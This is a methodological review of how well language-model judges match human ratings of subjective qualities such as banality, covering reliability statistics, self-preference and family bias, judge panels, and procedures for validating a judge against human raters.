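Averaging ratings over several replies raises the correlation because it reduces random error. Suppose that chatbots differ in boldness with a variance of 1, and that people's ratings and the judge's ratings each equal this boldness plus an error with a variance of 4 that changes from reply to reply. If the two errors are unrelated, the correlation for single replies is 1 / (1 + 4) = 0.20. Averaging 12 replies per chatbot cuts the error variance to 4/12, or 0.33, so the correlation between averages is 1 / (1 + 0.33) = 0.75. The judge is still no better at rating a single reply, and averaging would not remove a consistent error, such as mistaking one chatbot's ornate style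 for boldness.

The figures may also be higher than a researcher would get with a zero-shot prompt and a random sample, because the judges saw four rated examples and the researcher used the judges' own scores to select 300 replies that covered a wide range.

Han, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *How Trustworthy Are LLM-as-Judge Ratings for Interpretive Responses?*, found a similar contrast, with weaker evidence. Five language models wrote one-sentence interpretations of remarks from interviews with teachers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet rated them. Its ranking of the five models correlated at 0.60 with the human ranking, but with so few models, a correlation at least this high would occur by chance more than a quarter of the time. Claude and the human raters also ranked the same two models lowest, which would happen by chance one time in ten.

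When Claude rated single interpretations, its coherence ratings were almost useless because 59 of 60 were the top score. Its faithfulness ratings varied more, but it sometimes gave high ratings to empty text. For example, one interpretation repeated the topic of a remark without explaining what the speaker meant. Claude gave it the maximum for faithfulness, while people gave it 2.22 out of 5 overall. A judge with this weakness could miss banality in an accurate, on-topic text.

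A study of banality could therefore support a comparison of 25 newspapers' averages without supporting the rating of any particular column.

### Clearer questions

People and models agree more when the question is specific. In *JudgeProfile* (2026), the majority of judge models agreed with the majority of people in 54 of 55 comparisons of two replies on a particular attribute, but in only 13 of 22 comparisons of which reply was better overall. People also tended to agree with each other more about the attributes than about the overall choice. *JudgeProfile* classed most of the cases as contested, so the gap might be smaller for ordinary replies.

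A reference scale can help as well. *An Empirical Evaluation of LLMs for the Assessment of Subjective Qualities* (Ranade, 2025) compared how well people and models rated the formality of texts with and without such a scale. Both groups did significantly better with it, although people generally still did better than the models, which tended to rate texts as too formal. Because the scale helped people too, some of the improvement may come from raters agreeing on what each level of formality means.

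Defining a quality in more detail doesn't always bring a model's ratings closer to people's or correct the model's threshold for applying the label. When Bavaresco and colleagues used a prompt that explained the concept of safety in more detail for a set of chatbot conversations, agreement with people fell for two of three models and hardly changed for the third. Agreement had started near or below chance for all three, partly because models tended not to call any conversation "safe".

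Telling a judge what to count can produce much closer agreement, but the ratings may then measure a different quality. When Huang, Liu and colleagues (2026) rewrote a rubric in this way in *Does Capability Transfer to Subjective Behavior*, the spread of scores among strong judge models fell by 85%, but this shows agreement among models rather than with human raters. A banality rubric that counted clichés might also make models agree while missing trite thoughts expressed in fresh words.

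### Do judges agree with people as well as people agree with each other?

Huang and colleagues also make the stronger claim that judge models can match or exceed human agreement in a subjective field such as emotional support. Their main evidence is that the models' ratings agree with each other. The correlations for five individual judge models ranged from 0.47 to 0.63, and the correlation for the five combined was about 0.84, compared with about 0.45 among people.

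Huang and colleagues' comparison of the model judges with people is less favourable. On 64 real support conversations, the judges' scores correlated at about 0.40 with the participants' ratings. Many of those ratings were tied near the top of the scale, and Kendall's tau, adjusted for ties, was only 0.15. With so few conversations, the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.17 to 0.59, so the result doesn't establish whether the judges reached the human level. Huang and colleagues acknowledge that they still need a study in which people use the same rubric as the judges.

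Mukherjee, Hamna and colleagues (2026) tested this more directly in *The Geometry of LLM-as-Judge*. They compared ratings from five judge models with three human ratings of each of 1,182 answers to everyday questions in eight Indian languages. Of the three criteria, task quality covered requirements that a rater could check. They classed the other two as subjective, including hallucinations (invented information). The table gives the average correlation between pairs of raters.

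| Criterion | Two people | Two judges | A judge and a person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.474 | 0.530 | 0.418 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.357 | 0.356 | 0.207 |
| Hallucinations | 0.364 | 0.349 | 0.239 |

On task quality, agreement between model judges and people reached 88% of the level of agreement among people. On the other two criteria it reached only 58% and 66%, even though the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did. Agreement among judges is therefore poor evidence that they agree with people. The languages may have made the task harder for the models, but they don't explain the difference between criteria, because the same raters scored the same answers on all three.

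The choice of comparison can change whether the judges appear to do better or worse than a person. When Mukherjee and colleagues correlated the judges' ratings with the average of all three people's, the correlation for task quality rose from 0.418 to 0.519, above the 0.474 between two people. As in Chiang and Lee's story experiment, the average was easier to match than a single person's ratings. In a fairer test, Mukherjee and colleagues compared both the judges and one person with the average of the other two people. The typical judge did worse than the person on all three criteria. The best judge did slightly better than the person on task quality but not on the subjective criteria.

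Other reports of human-level judges involve questions on which people agree closely. In *Judge's Verdict* (2025), 27 of 54 judge models reached human-like agreement on a task where the average kappa between people was 0.80. *Can LLMs Discover Scientific Laws in Real and Parallel Worlds?* (2026) reports kappas from 0.77 to 0.84 between judges and people on three defined criteria, within the range for pairs of human experts. However, the judges were compared with the combined labels of five experts, which are easier to match than a single expert's labels.

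JUDGE-BENCH, which Huang and colleagues cite, doesn't support a general claim of human-level judging either. GPT-4o exceeded the estimated human limit on recipes but fell below it on every other data set with such an estimate, though those estimates are somewhat too high. Overall, the evidence supports human-level judging on some well-defined tasks, but not across subjective qualities in general.

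### Evidence that raters can point to

The most consistent pattern is that model ratings come closest to human ratings when the relevant evidence is visible in the text. A refusal or a warning is easy to identify in a chatbot's reply. It is harder to judge whether the chatbot was too deferential, because that depends on how much deference was appropriate in the situation, and even the judge models agreed poorly on this. The results for specific attributes and for task quality fit the same pattern.

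Disagreement among people explains only part of why the judges did worse on deference than on guardedness. Even a perfect judge's correlation with an average human rating can't be expected to exceed the square root of that rating's reliability. For guardedness, that limit is √0.43, or 0.66, and the judges reached 0.60. For deference, it is √0.20, or 0.45, and they reached only 0.14. These limits are rough because they rest on about three ratings per reply, but the judges clearly missed more of what people saw in deference.

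A text can have a concrete subject without giving raters visible evidence of the quality they are rating. GPT-4o's familiarity ratings matched people's somewhat better for metaphors about mental characteristics (0.77) than for those about physical ones (0.60), although each group contained only 62 metaphors. A clear definition seems to help mainly when it directs raters to the same evidence. For almost any quality, the correlation is higher when the texts vary widely in that quality, so this variation explains differences between collections of texts better than differences between qualities.

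Model judges can also rely too much on features that are easy to see, such as length. Across the 25 chatbots, the judges' verbosity ratings correlated at 0.87 with the number of words, compared with 0.44 for people's ratings. Much of that gap may be due to random error in the human ratings, whose averages had a reliability of only 0.31. Correcting for this would raise the correlation for people's ratings to about 0.79.

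Researchers can expect models to agree with people more closely on whether a sentence contains a stock phrase than on how banal it is overall. Stock phrases are visible in the text, and the familiarity results suggest that models can recognise many of them. Whether a plainly worded thought is trite depends more on the reader and the context. The same is true of engagingness and boldness, and models matched human ratings of both poorly in single replies.

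## Do the ratings reflect the models' own taste?

Language models have writing habits, such as ending a paragraph with a tidy moral. A model may not rate its own habits as banal when they appear in other text. Its banality ratings would then be least reliable for text that resembles its own.

Three effects can make a judge model more favourable than people. *Leniency* benefits all text, as when GPT-4 overrated mundane, motivational and pseudo-profound sentences alike. A preference for machine-written text benefits whatever language models write. *Self-preference* benefits the judge's own text, or text like it, beyond what human raters find in it. This invented example shows all three in average banality ratings, where lower is more favourable:

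| Author of the texts | People | Judge | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 3.0 | 2.5 | −0.5 |
| Other models | 3.4 | 2.6 | −0.8 |
| The judge model | 3.4 | 2.2 | −1.2 |

The judge generally rates texts as 0.5 points less banal than people do. It takes off another 0.3 points if any model wrote the text, and a further 0.4 if the judge wrote it itself. People rate the judge's own texts as more banal than the human-written ones, but because of these extra deductions, the judge rates them as less banal.

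Leniency alone doesn't change a ranking. A preference for machine-written text distorts comparisons between journalists and chatbots, but not a ranking of journalists who all write without AI. A model's preference for its own writing also distorts comparisons between chatbots.

### Recognition, familiarity or quality

In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) proposed that models favour their own text because they recognise it. They found a linear correlation between how well a model could identify its own text and how strongly it favoured that text. But text like a model's own is also easy for it to predict, so the model may favour such text because it is familiar, without identifying the author. A third possibility is that the model's own text is better.

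*Beyond the Surface* (2025) deals with the third possibility. Many earlier tests compared the scores a judge gave its own replies with the scores it gave other models' replies, so a fair judge that wrote well would look biased. The paper instead compares the judge's score for its own reply with a "gold judgement", a trusted score for the same reply. The difference between the two still includes general leniency, because a judge that gives its own reply 8 when the gold judgement is 7 might add a point to every reply.

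Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026), in *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, use a ratio to separate self-preference from leniency. They divide the rate at which a judge wrongly passes its own failed work by the rate at which it wrongly passes failed work from unrelated models. A judge that passes 30% of its own failures and 20% of the unrelated models' failures has a ratio of 1.5. If it passes 30% of both, the ratio is 1, which means the judge is lenient but doesn't favor its own work.

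On computer programs, where tests determine what is correct, most of the twelve judges had ratios clearly above 1. GPT-5's was about 20, although 97% of its verdicts were right. It rarely erred about other models' programs, which makes a high ratio easier to reach. A high ratio also doesn't prove favouritism, because a model that overlooks a special case when it writes a program may well overlook it again when it checks the program. Similarly, a model rating banality could miss the clichés in its own text even if it doesn't recognise the text as its own.

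Results were more mixed on medical advice, where many of the criteria were subjective. Six judges were clearly more generous to their own replies, four were clearly stricter with them, and two showed no clear difference. GPT-5 again had the highest ratio, at 1.54. This test used the majority vote of five language models as its standard, so it could not detect a bias that most of the five shared.

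Pombal and colleagues also found that self-preference was much stronger when a judge chose between two texts than when it scored each separately. They used a benchmark where a program can check whether instructions were followed. The result is mildly reassuring for banality ratings, which usually concern one sentence at a time.

*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for quality and for how harshly each judge scored. Labels naming the author did change the scores. On one measure, a judge's own text averaged 5.16 when the label correctly named the judge and 4.60 when it named another source. Familiarity can't explain the difference, because the text was the same under both labels. Familiarity could still affect ratings when there are no labels, as in the banality prompt. Researchers can avoid the label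 effect by leaving authors' names out of the prompt.

### Changing the judge instead of the text

*Rating the Pitch, Not the Product* includes a simple test for family preference, a judge's preference for text by models from the same developer's series as itself. Participants had worked with either GPT or Claude models, and GPT-5 rated their images, messages and acronyms from 1 to 5.

| Work produced with | GPT-5's average | People's average | Gap |
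|---|---|---|---|
| GPT models | 3.85 | 3.52 | +0.33 |
| Claude models | 3.56 | 3.40 | +0.15 |

(The second gap differs from the subtraction because of rounding.) GPT-5 rated both families higher than people did, and the difference was 0.18 points larger for its own family. With a p-value of 0.07, the true value of that extra difference could be anywhere from about zero to nearly 0.4.

Even a firmer difference would have several possible explanations. Participants helped write the texts, and OpenAI's DALL-E 3 drew the images for both model families. People also gave the GPT work somewhat higher ratings, so GPT-5 may exaggerate differences in quality that people see too. GPT-5 was one of the three GPT models that participants used, so the test can't separate a preference for its own text from a preference for other GPT models' text. Using a Claude model as the judge could help identify the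 cause. If it overrated the GPT work by just as much, the cause would probably be the work, not the judge's model family.

Awuni, Achenie and colleagues (2026), in *Who Judges Matters*, ran this kind of test with four families of open models: Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi. For 194 general chatbot prompts, a judge from each family compared replies from every pair of families, in both orders. No judge rated its own replies. The table shows each family's average share of the vote, where 0.5 is an even split.

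| Family that wrote the replies | Share from its own family's judge | Share from the other three judges | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 0.620 | 0.544 | +0.076 |
| Llama | 0.542 | 0.509 | +0.034 |
| Gemma | 0.543 | 0.459 | +0.084 |
| Yi | 0.497 | 0.421 | +0.076 |

Comparing different judges' verdicts on the same family's replies removes differences in quality between families. By this measure, the Yi judge favours its own family as much as the Qwen judge does. Comparing one judge's verdicts on different families would be misleading, because the other judges also rated Qwen's replies highly and Yi's poorly. The Qwen judge gave Qwen's replies a share of 0.62 and the other families' an average of 0.46, an apparent bias of 0.16, while the same calculation for the Yi judge gives a bias of almost exactly zero.

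Awuni and colleagues had human verdicts on quality for 248 of the comparisons, and taking these into account did not shrink the judges' preference for replies from their own family. They measured a reply's familiarity by the average probability the judge gave each token, which was about 0.50 for replies from the judge's own family and 0.25 for replies from the others. Accounting for familiarity reduced the preference by 61%, and the rest was still statistically significant. The reduction doesn't prove that familiarity causes the preference, because familiarity and family overlap so closely.

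The experiment may also understate the preference, because judges chose a different reply in 55% of cases when the order was reversed, and the researchers counted those cases as ties. Not every study finds an effect. Mukherjee and colleagues checked answers to health questions in three Indian languages and found that judges treated their own family's answers almost exactly as other judges did, with a difference of at most 0.035 standard deviations. Family preference therefore seems real but modest, and it varies with the models and the task.

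### Stories with no clichés, according to the judge

A judge can also favour text from models outside its own family. Tutone and colleagues took 100 stories that people had posted on a Reddit writing forum and had five models (Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5.2, Mistral Large 3 and DeepSeek-V3.2) write 20 stories each. The judge, Llama 3.3 70B, belonged to none of these models' families. Neither the judge nor the 115 human participants were told who wrote each story. The judge rated each quality in a separate prompt.

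| Quality | People: human stories | People: machine stories | Judge: human stories | Judge: machine stories |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Authenticity | 3.27 | 3.50 | 4.42 | 4.97 |
| Effectiveness | 3.32 | 3.48 | 4.61 | 5.00 |
| Elaboration | 3.17 | 3.54 | 4.86 | 5.00 |
| Fluency | 3.44 | 3.63 | 4.43 | 5.00 |
| Flexibility | 3.04 | 3.23 | 4.34 | 4.98 |
| Novelty | 3.03 | 3.18 | 4.20 | 4.90 |
| Originality | 3.13 | 3.18 | 4.68 | 5.00 |
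| Surprise | 3.20 | 3.07 | 4.77 | 4.90 |
| Usefulness | 3.03 | 3.12 | 3.53 | 4.07 |
| Value | 2.90 | 3.08 | 4.65 | 5.00 |
| Creativity | 3.16 | 3.27 | 4.90 | 5.00 |

People saw little difference between the two sets of stories, rating the machine stories significantly higher only for authenticity and elaboration (richness of detail). The judge rated them significantly higher on all eleven qualities.

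The originality row is the closest to banality, because originality was defined as whether a story avoids clichés and commonplaces. Reversing the judge's ratings to measure banality would show none in any machine story, although people's average rating for originality was only 3.18.

The judge's ratings differ from people's mostly because the judge is more lenient. Averaged over the eleven qualities, it rated the human stories 1.3 points higher than people did. It rated the machine stories 0.40 points higher than the human ones, while people rated them 0.14 higher, so the judge's additional preference for machine text was about 0.26 points. For novelty the additional preference was 0.55. For creativity there was none, since the judge and people both rated the machine stories about 0.1 higher. But the judge had already given the human stories 4.90 out of 5 for creativity, so it could hardly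 rate the machine stories any higher.

The prompt may have caused some of the leniency. People rated the stories from poor to excellent, but the judge's instructions reserved a 5 for "clear, strong, unambiguous evidence" of the quality. A story with one clearly original idea could deserve a 5 on the judge's scale and a 3 on the one people used.

The preference for machine text may also have other causes. The human stories came from an internet forum and answered different writing prompts from the machine stories. Also, 91% of the participants were native Italian speakers, and Gemini 3 Pro translated the human stories into Italian. The translation may have corrected clumsy sentences in the English originals. If so, and if the judge was given the originals, it evaluated rougher versions of the human stories than many participants did.

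Tutone and colleagues call the preference a self-preference bias, but no Llama model wrote any of the stories. It is more accurately a preference for machine-written text, or for some feature that was more common in the machine stories. The experiment used only one judge, so it can't show how common the preference is among models. Llama 3.3 is also older than the models that wrote the stories, and a newer judge might favour their stories less.

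The judge was not much better at ranking the human stories. For surprise, Kendall's tau between its ratings and people's was 0.01, so its ratings were almost unrelated to how surprising readers found the stories. Tau was 0.23 for creativity and highest for elaboration, at 0.31. Each story had only about two human ratings, so even an excellent judge would not have achieved a high tau.

The judge's creativity ratings also seemed to measure something different from people's. People's ratings were most closely related to qualities such as novelty, originality and surprise, while the judge's were most closely related to elaboration and unrelated to surprise. This pattern comes from a small part of the collection, because the judge rated so few stories below 5 for creativity. Still, it resembles the results for ornate nonsense, where models also gave higher ratings to elaborate wording.

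Tutone and colleagues found that the more predictable a story was to the judge, the more original and novel the judge tended to rate it. This is surprising because a model can easily predict its own kind of writing, and so might be expected to find it more banal. The difference between the two sets of stories may explain part of the result, if the machine stories were both more predictable and more highly rated. Among the machine stories alone, a related measure of predictability had almost no relationship with the ratings.

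### Why a panel of judges doesn't solve the problem

A panel of models from different companies should reduce self-preference, since each model's preference for its own text then has less influence on the average. Pombal and colleagues found that a majority vote of five models reduced self-preference but did not eliminate it. The results also depend on which models are included. Awuni and colleagues found that changing which model families were on the panel altered 18.5% of the outcomes, compared with a panel that represented all four families equally.

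A panel can't remove a taste that its members share. If every judge rates ornate sentences as fresh, their average rating will be high too. Mukherjee and colleagues' study of answers in Indian languages suggests that judges do share such tendencies. On linguistic acceptability, for example, the judges agreed with each other about as much as people did with each other, but much less with people. Independent random errors alone would not make the judges agree so much more with each other than with people.

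The correlations between judges, between people and between the two groups give a rough estimate of what an ideal panel could achieve. With very many judges and very many people, the correlation between the two groups' averages would approach

> judge–person correlation / √(judge–judge correlation × person–person correlation)

For linguistic acceptability, this ratio is 0.207 / √(0.356 × 0.357), or 0.58. It would be 1 if the judges and people had the same standards.

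The table compares this limit with the results of actual panels, converted from the angles that Mukherjee and colleagues report. The middle three columns show correlations with the average of two people.

| Criterion | One judge | Five judges | One other person | Limit for very many judges and people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Task quality | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| Linguistic acceptability | 0.25 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.58 |
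| Hallucinations | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.67 |

A panel of five model judges did better than a single judge on every criterion, and better than a single person on task quality. On the other two criteria, the panel did worse than a single person, even though having five raters gave it an advantage.

Mukherjee and colleagues go further and estimate that no panel of such judges, however large, would match one person on those two criteria. This is probably too pessimistic, because they assume that the gain from each extra judge shrinks by a constant factor, while the gains from averaging normally shrink more slowly. By the usual formula, eight or nine such judges would match one person on hallucinations, and a very large panel would roughly match one person on linguistic acceptability. The limits in the last column are the more serious problem, because a researcher who wants to know what readers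 in general think needs to match more than one reader.

It is also doubtful whether these results concern taste. The hallucinations criterion was a yes-or-no judgement of whether an answer contained unsupported content, which is largely a factual question even if the raters often disagreed. The judges may have lacked the relevant knowledge, or some raters may have checked less carefully than others. Linguistic acceptability, meaning whether a sentence sounds natural to a native speaker, is closer to a subjective quality, but models may do worse on it simply because they know these languages less well than English.

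The same researchers' data on health advice show a clearer difference in priorities. When choosing the better of two answers, models agreed with each other much more (kappa 0.445) than with people (0.128). In the examples that Mukherjee and colleagues examined, the models favored medically complete answers, while people cared more about whether the advice was affordable and emotionally reassuring.

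Choosing judges from different companies doesn't guarantee different tastes. In the health data, the three pairs of judges with the most similar ratings each combined models from two companies, and the most similar pair was GPT-4o and a Qwen model. Models from different companies are often trained on much of the same text and then refined in similar ways, so their standards may be alike even if each slightly favours its own model family.

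*CLIN* tested panels on qualities closer to banality. Five people rated each of its 200 Persian texts. The table shows rank correlations with the average human rating for two panels that voted and for one whose members could revise their ratings after reading each other's comments.

| Panel | Originality | Creativity | Attractiveness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, by vote | 0.41 | 0.31 | 0.06 |
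| DeepSeek, Llama 4 and Gemma 3, by vote | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.03 |
| Claude, Gemini and GPT-5, after debate | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.12 |

None of the panels consistently did better than the best single model for each quality. The supposedly weaker trio had the highest correlation for creativity. A panel may still be useful to a researcher who doesn't know which model is best, because finding out requires human ratings. But neither voting nor debate made the models' ratings of attractiveness useful, since the correlations were too small to distinguish from zero.

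### Using the models' consensus as the standard

*EigenBench* (Chang, Piff and colleagues, 2025) aims to measure how well language models live up to a set of values, such as kindness or respect for tradition. It uses the models' own consensus as the standard, instead of comparing their judgements with people's. The method uses no correct answers because reasonable judges can disagree about whether a reply is kind or merely fawning.

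Each model compares pairs of other models' replies using a written list of criteria. From these comparisons, the method estimates how much each judge favours each model, expressed as shares that add up to 1. A model's final score is a weighted average of its shares, with higher-scoring judges given more weight. Since the scores and weights depend on each other, a program starts with equal weights and recalculates until the numbers stop changing. The method assumes that a model that behaves more kindly is also a better judge of kindness.

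In this invented example, three models rate how fresh each other's writing is. A and B write in an ornate style and favor it in their ratings, while C writes plainly.

| Judge | Share for A | Share for B | Share for C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| B | 0.4 | 0.5 | 0.1 |
| C | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |

If all three judges had equal weight, C would score 0.27. With EigenBench's weights, C scores 0.20 and A and B score 0.40 each, because A and B rate each other highly and so gain influence as judges. If readers prefer plain writing, the weighting moves the scores away from their preference.

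Chang and colleagues estimate a separate "judge lens" for each model, which describes the aspects of the criteria that influence its ratings. This can reveal where models disagree, but not a preference that they all share, because the method compares the models only with each other.

The premise that good performers are good judges is also risky when models are rating banality. A model that writes fresh prose may well be good at spotting stale prose, but the method identifies the freshest writer from the models' own votes. If the models shared a liking for ornate prose, the most ornate writers would get the most influence. EigenBench's scores are a reasonable measure of what a group of models values, but they can't replace readers' ratings of banality.

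## How are model ratings checked against human raters?

Suppose a researcher wants a judge model to rate the banality of ten thousand sentences from newspaper columns. A check on a small sample shows how far to rely on the ratings:

1. Write down what "banal" means and whose judgement counts, such as that of regular newspaper readers.
2. Draw about 200 sentences at random from the ten thousand, and leave them untouched until the prompt is final.
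3. Ask at least three readers to rate every sentence, using the same definition and scale labels as the prompt.
4. Have the readers work separately, without knowing who wrote a sentence or how the model rated it.
5. Calculate how closely the readers agree with one another.
6. Run the judge model on the same sentences, and compare its agreement with the readers to their agreement with each other.

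### Choosing the raters and the sentences

How accurate a model judge appears can depend on which human raters it is compared with. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied whether chatbots' replies to people in distress endorsed the user's account of what happened or who was to blame. Two judge models agreed substantially with clinically trained raters. Ordinary raters, deciding by majority vote, caught only 60% of the endorsements that both trained raters had identified. A researcher who had only the ordinary raters' verdicts might have concluded that the models were flagging endorsements that weren't there.

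Banality has no recognized experts in the way that medical diagnosis has clinicians, so the right raters depend on the conclusion the researcher wants to draw. Readers' ratings support claims about how readers will react, and editors' ratings support claims about professional standards. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, recommend at least three raters, because with two a researcher can learn only which rater the model resembles more.

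Researchers often choose items to cover the whole scale, since a random sample may contain few extreme ones. As with reliability, the wider spread raises the correlation without making the judge better. Suppose the judge's rating and the readers' average each equal a sentence's banality, as a very large group of readers would rate it, plus an unrelated error with a variance of 0.5. If banality also has a variance of 0.5 in the newspaper sentences, the correlation in a random sample is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5) = 0.50. In a sample with equal numbers of sentences at each point from 1 to 5, banality has a variance of 2, so the correlation rises to 2 / (2 + 0.5) = 0.80. The typical gap in points between the judge and the readers is the same in both samples, so it is worth reporting too. Researchers who add extreme sentences can then weight each kind of sentence by how common it is in the full collection.

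Researchers should also avoid using the sample to write the prompt. If they try many prompts on the same sentences and report the best result, some of that result is luck. For example, if 20 prompts all had a true correlation of 0.50 with readers, and chance affected each one separately, the best would reach about 0.68 on 50 sentences. In practice, chance affects prompts tested on the same sentences in similar ways, so the gain from picking the best one would be smaller, but it would still disappear on new sentences.

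Raters who see the model's score for a sentence may drift towards it, and raters who know that a machine wrote the sentence may judge it more harshly. In *Beyond Belief*, Kanaan, Lee and colleagues (2026) took precautions against both problems. They asked two people how trustworthy 180 machine-written claims would seem to an average reader. The rating sheets showed only each claim's identifier, topic and text, and omitted the name of the model that wrote it and all of the judge model's output. The researchers also fixed the rule for sampling the claims before anyone rated them.

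### Which statistic answers which question

| Question about the judge | Statistic |
|---|---|
| Does it put the sentences in the same order as readers do? | Rank correlation (Spearman or Kendall) |
| Does it give them the same numbers? | ICC for absolute agreement |
| Does it sort them into the same categories, such as banal or not? | Cohen's kappa |
| Are its ratings too high or too low overall? | Mean difference |
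| How far off is a typical rating? | Mean absolute difference |

A judge can do well on one of these and badly on another. In *BenGER*, Nagl, Mayrhofer and colleagues (2026) reported several of them for judge models that grade German law exams. People wrote 30 of the 45 solutions, half of them with AI help, and language models wrote the other 15. Three reviewers graded each solution from 0 to 100 without knowing where it came from. The judge models had a model solution and a detailed rubric, so their task was better defined than rating banality.

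On the 30 human-written solutions, the grades from the main judge, GPT-5.4-mini, correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average. Kappa for agreement on pass or fail was 0.60. The judge's grades differed from the reviewers' average by a mean of 10.8 points in absolute terms, but the mean signed difference was almost exactly zero because high and low errors cancelled out.

The mean difference is most informative when researchers calculate it separately for each kind of text. The table shows how many points each judge's grades were above or below the reviewers' average.

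| Judge | Solutions by people | Solutions by models |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.0 | −0.5 |
| Opus 4.7 | −2.1 | +1.4 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | +0.6 | +6.9 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | +2.1 | +5.8 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | +6.8 | +18.2 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | +8.7 | +16.7 |

Five of the six judges gave more generous scores to the machine-written solutions, which fits the preference for machine-written stories that Tutone and colleagues found. Because there were only 15 such solutions, the shift is clear only for Gemini 3.1 Pro, at about 11 points.

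A large mean difference is easier to correct than errors that vary widely. Gemini's grades for the machine-written solutions were 18 points too high on average, but its errors had a standard deviation of only 8 points. GPT-5.4-mini's errors averaged almost zero but had a standard deviation of 16 points. Subtracting 18 points from each of Gemini's grades would make it the more accurate judge of these solutions, though researchers would need to test the correction on new ones.

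When nearly all the ratings are the same, a model can agree closely with human raters but correlate weakly with them. Calderon and colleagues found an example in SummEval, where 89% of the human ratings for consistency are a 5, so a judge that always answered 5 would match 89% of them. Mistral 7B also gave mostly 5s, while other models gave a 5 only about 30% of the time. Mistral's consistency ratings were therefore the closest to people's, even though its correlation with people across all four of SummEval's qualities was 0.12, the lowest of six models.

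Rare qualities cause a similar problem for kappa. Chi and colleagues dealt with it by first recording whether a behaviour was present and, if so, how strong it was. A researcher who expects few banal sentences could likewise ask whether a sentence is banal before asking how banal it is.

### A fair comparison with people

Researchers often compare the judge with the average of several people, and then set the result beside the correlation between two individuals. As in Chiang and Lee's story experiment, this favours the judge, because an average is easier to match than one person's ratings. If any two readers correlate at *r*, one more reader of the same kind would correlate with the average of *k* others at

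> *r* × √(*k* / (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*))

With *r* = 0.40, the results are as follows.

| Number of readers in the average | 1 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation of one more reader with it | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.52 | 0.55 | 0.61 |

A judge exactly as good as one more reader would therefore score 0.52 against the average of three readers. That would make it look better than a human, because two readers score only 0.40 against each other.

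Holding out a rater, as Mukherjee and colleagues did, makes the comparison fair. With three readers, the researcher correlates reader A's ratings with the average of B's and C's, then correlates the judge's ratings with that same average. Repeating this for B and C gives three comparisons between the judge and a person. If a paper reports only the correlation between raters, the formula gives a rough estimate of how well a held-out person would have correlated with the average of the others.

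### Fifty stories and two students

Padmakumar, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Memorization*, used a judge model to rate the quality of story endings, lines of poetry and practical solutions to problems with household objects. To check it, they had two computer science PhD students rate 50 texts of each type with the judge's own rubric. On the stories, the students' ratings correlated at 0.73, and the judge's correlated with the students' average at 0.53. Padmakumar and colleagues took this as confirmation that the judge could stand in for people. (They name the judge as GPT-4o-mini in one sentence and GPT-4o in another, so it is unclear which model they checked.)

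Fifty texts leave a lot of room for chance. To calculate the margin of error, statisticians first convert the correlation to a scale on which the error is roughly symmetrical:

> *z* = ½ ln((1 + *r*) / (1 − *r*)), with a standard error of 1 / √(*n* − 3)

Here *z* is 0.590 and the standard error is 1 / √47, or 0.146. The 95% interval runs 1.96 standard errors in each direction, from 0.304 to 0.876. This converts back to correlations of about 0.30 to 0.70, so the judge could be rather poor or fairly good. With 200 stories and the same correlation, the correlation interval would be 0.42 to 0.62.

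The students' own inconsistency also lowers the judge's score. The correction for this is

> corrected correlation = observed correlation / √(reliability of the human average)

The Spearman–Brown formula gives a reliability of 2 × 0.73 / 1.73 = 0.84 for the average of the two students' ratings. The corrected correlation is 0.53 / √0.84, or about 0.58. This estimates the judge's correlation with the average rating of a very large group of similar students. The interval becomes 0.32 to 0.77 if we treat the students' reliability as known.

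The last two columns of the table apply the correction and the formula for one more rater to all three types of text.

| Text | Two students | Judge and their average | 95% interval | Corrected for human noise | Expected for a third student |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stories | 0.73 | 0.53 | 0.30–0.70 | 0.58 | 0.78 |
| Poetry | 0.78 | 0.61 | 0.40–0.76 | 0.65 | 0.83 |
| Practical solutions | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.41–0.77 | 0.68 | 0.76 |

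Noise in the human ratings explains only a small part of the judge's shortfall. On every type of text, the judge scored lower than a third student probably would have. The evidence is strongest for stories and poetry, where the correlation expected of a third student is above the top of the judge's interval. But that expected correlation also comes from only 50 texts. The students' true correlation on stories could be as low as 0.57, which would lower the expected correlation for stories from 0.78 to 0.64.

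The correction becomes unreliable when human raters barely agree. If their average rating has a reliability of 0.10, dividing by √0.10 more than triples both the judge's correlation and its margin of error. Researchers should therefore report the corrected figure alongside the original.

### The alternative annotator test

Calderon and colleagues turned the held-out comparison into a pass-or-fail test, the *alternative annotator test*. If a model passes, they consider it justified to use the model instead of recruiting another human rater.

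The researcher leaves out one reader and checks, for each sentence, whether the judge's rating or that reader's is closer to the other readers' ratings. Suppose reader A gives a sentence a 2 for banality, B and C each give it a 3, and the judge gives it a 4. With A left out, A and the judge are both one point away from B and C, so they tie. With B left out, the remaining ratings are 2 and 3. The judge's distance from them is √((2² + 1²) / 2) = 1.58, and B's is √((1² + 0²) / 2) = 0.71, so B is closer.

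Across all the sentences, the researcher calculates the share on which the judge is at least as close as A, and the share on which A is at least as close as the judge. Ties count towards both. Because a judge model is so much cheaper than a person, the researcher then subtracts a *cost allowance*, ε, from A's share. The judge beats A if

> judge's share > A's share − ε

by more than chance can explain. The *winning rate* is the proportion of readers whom the judge beats, after a correction for testing several readers, and the judge passes if it is at least 0.5. Calderon and colleagues suggest an allowance of 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for trained raters and 0.1 for crowd workers, and find that 50 to 100 items are usually enough.

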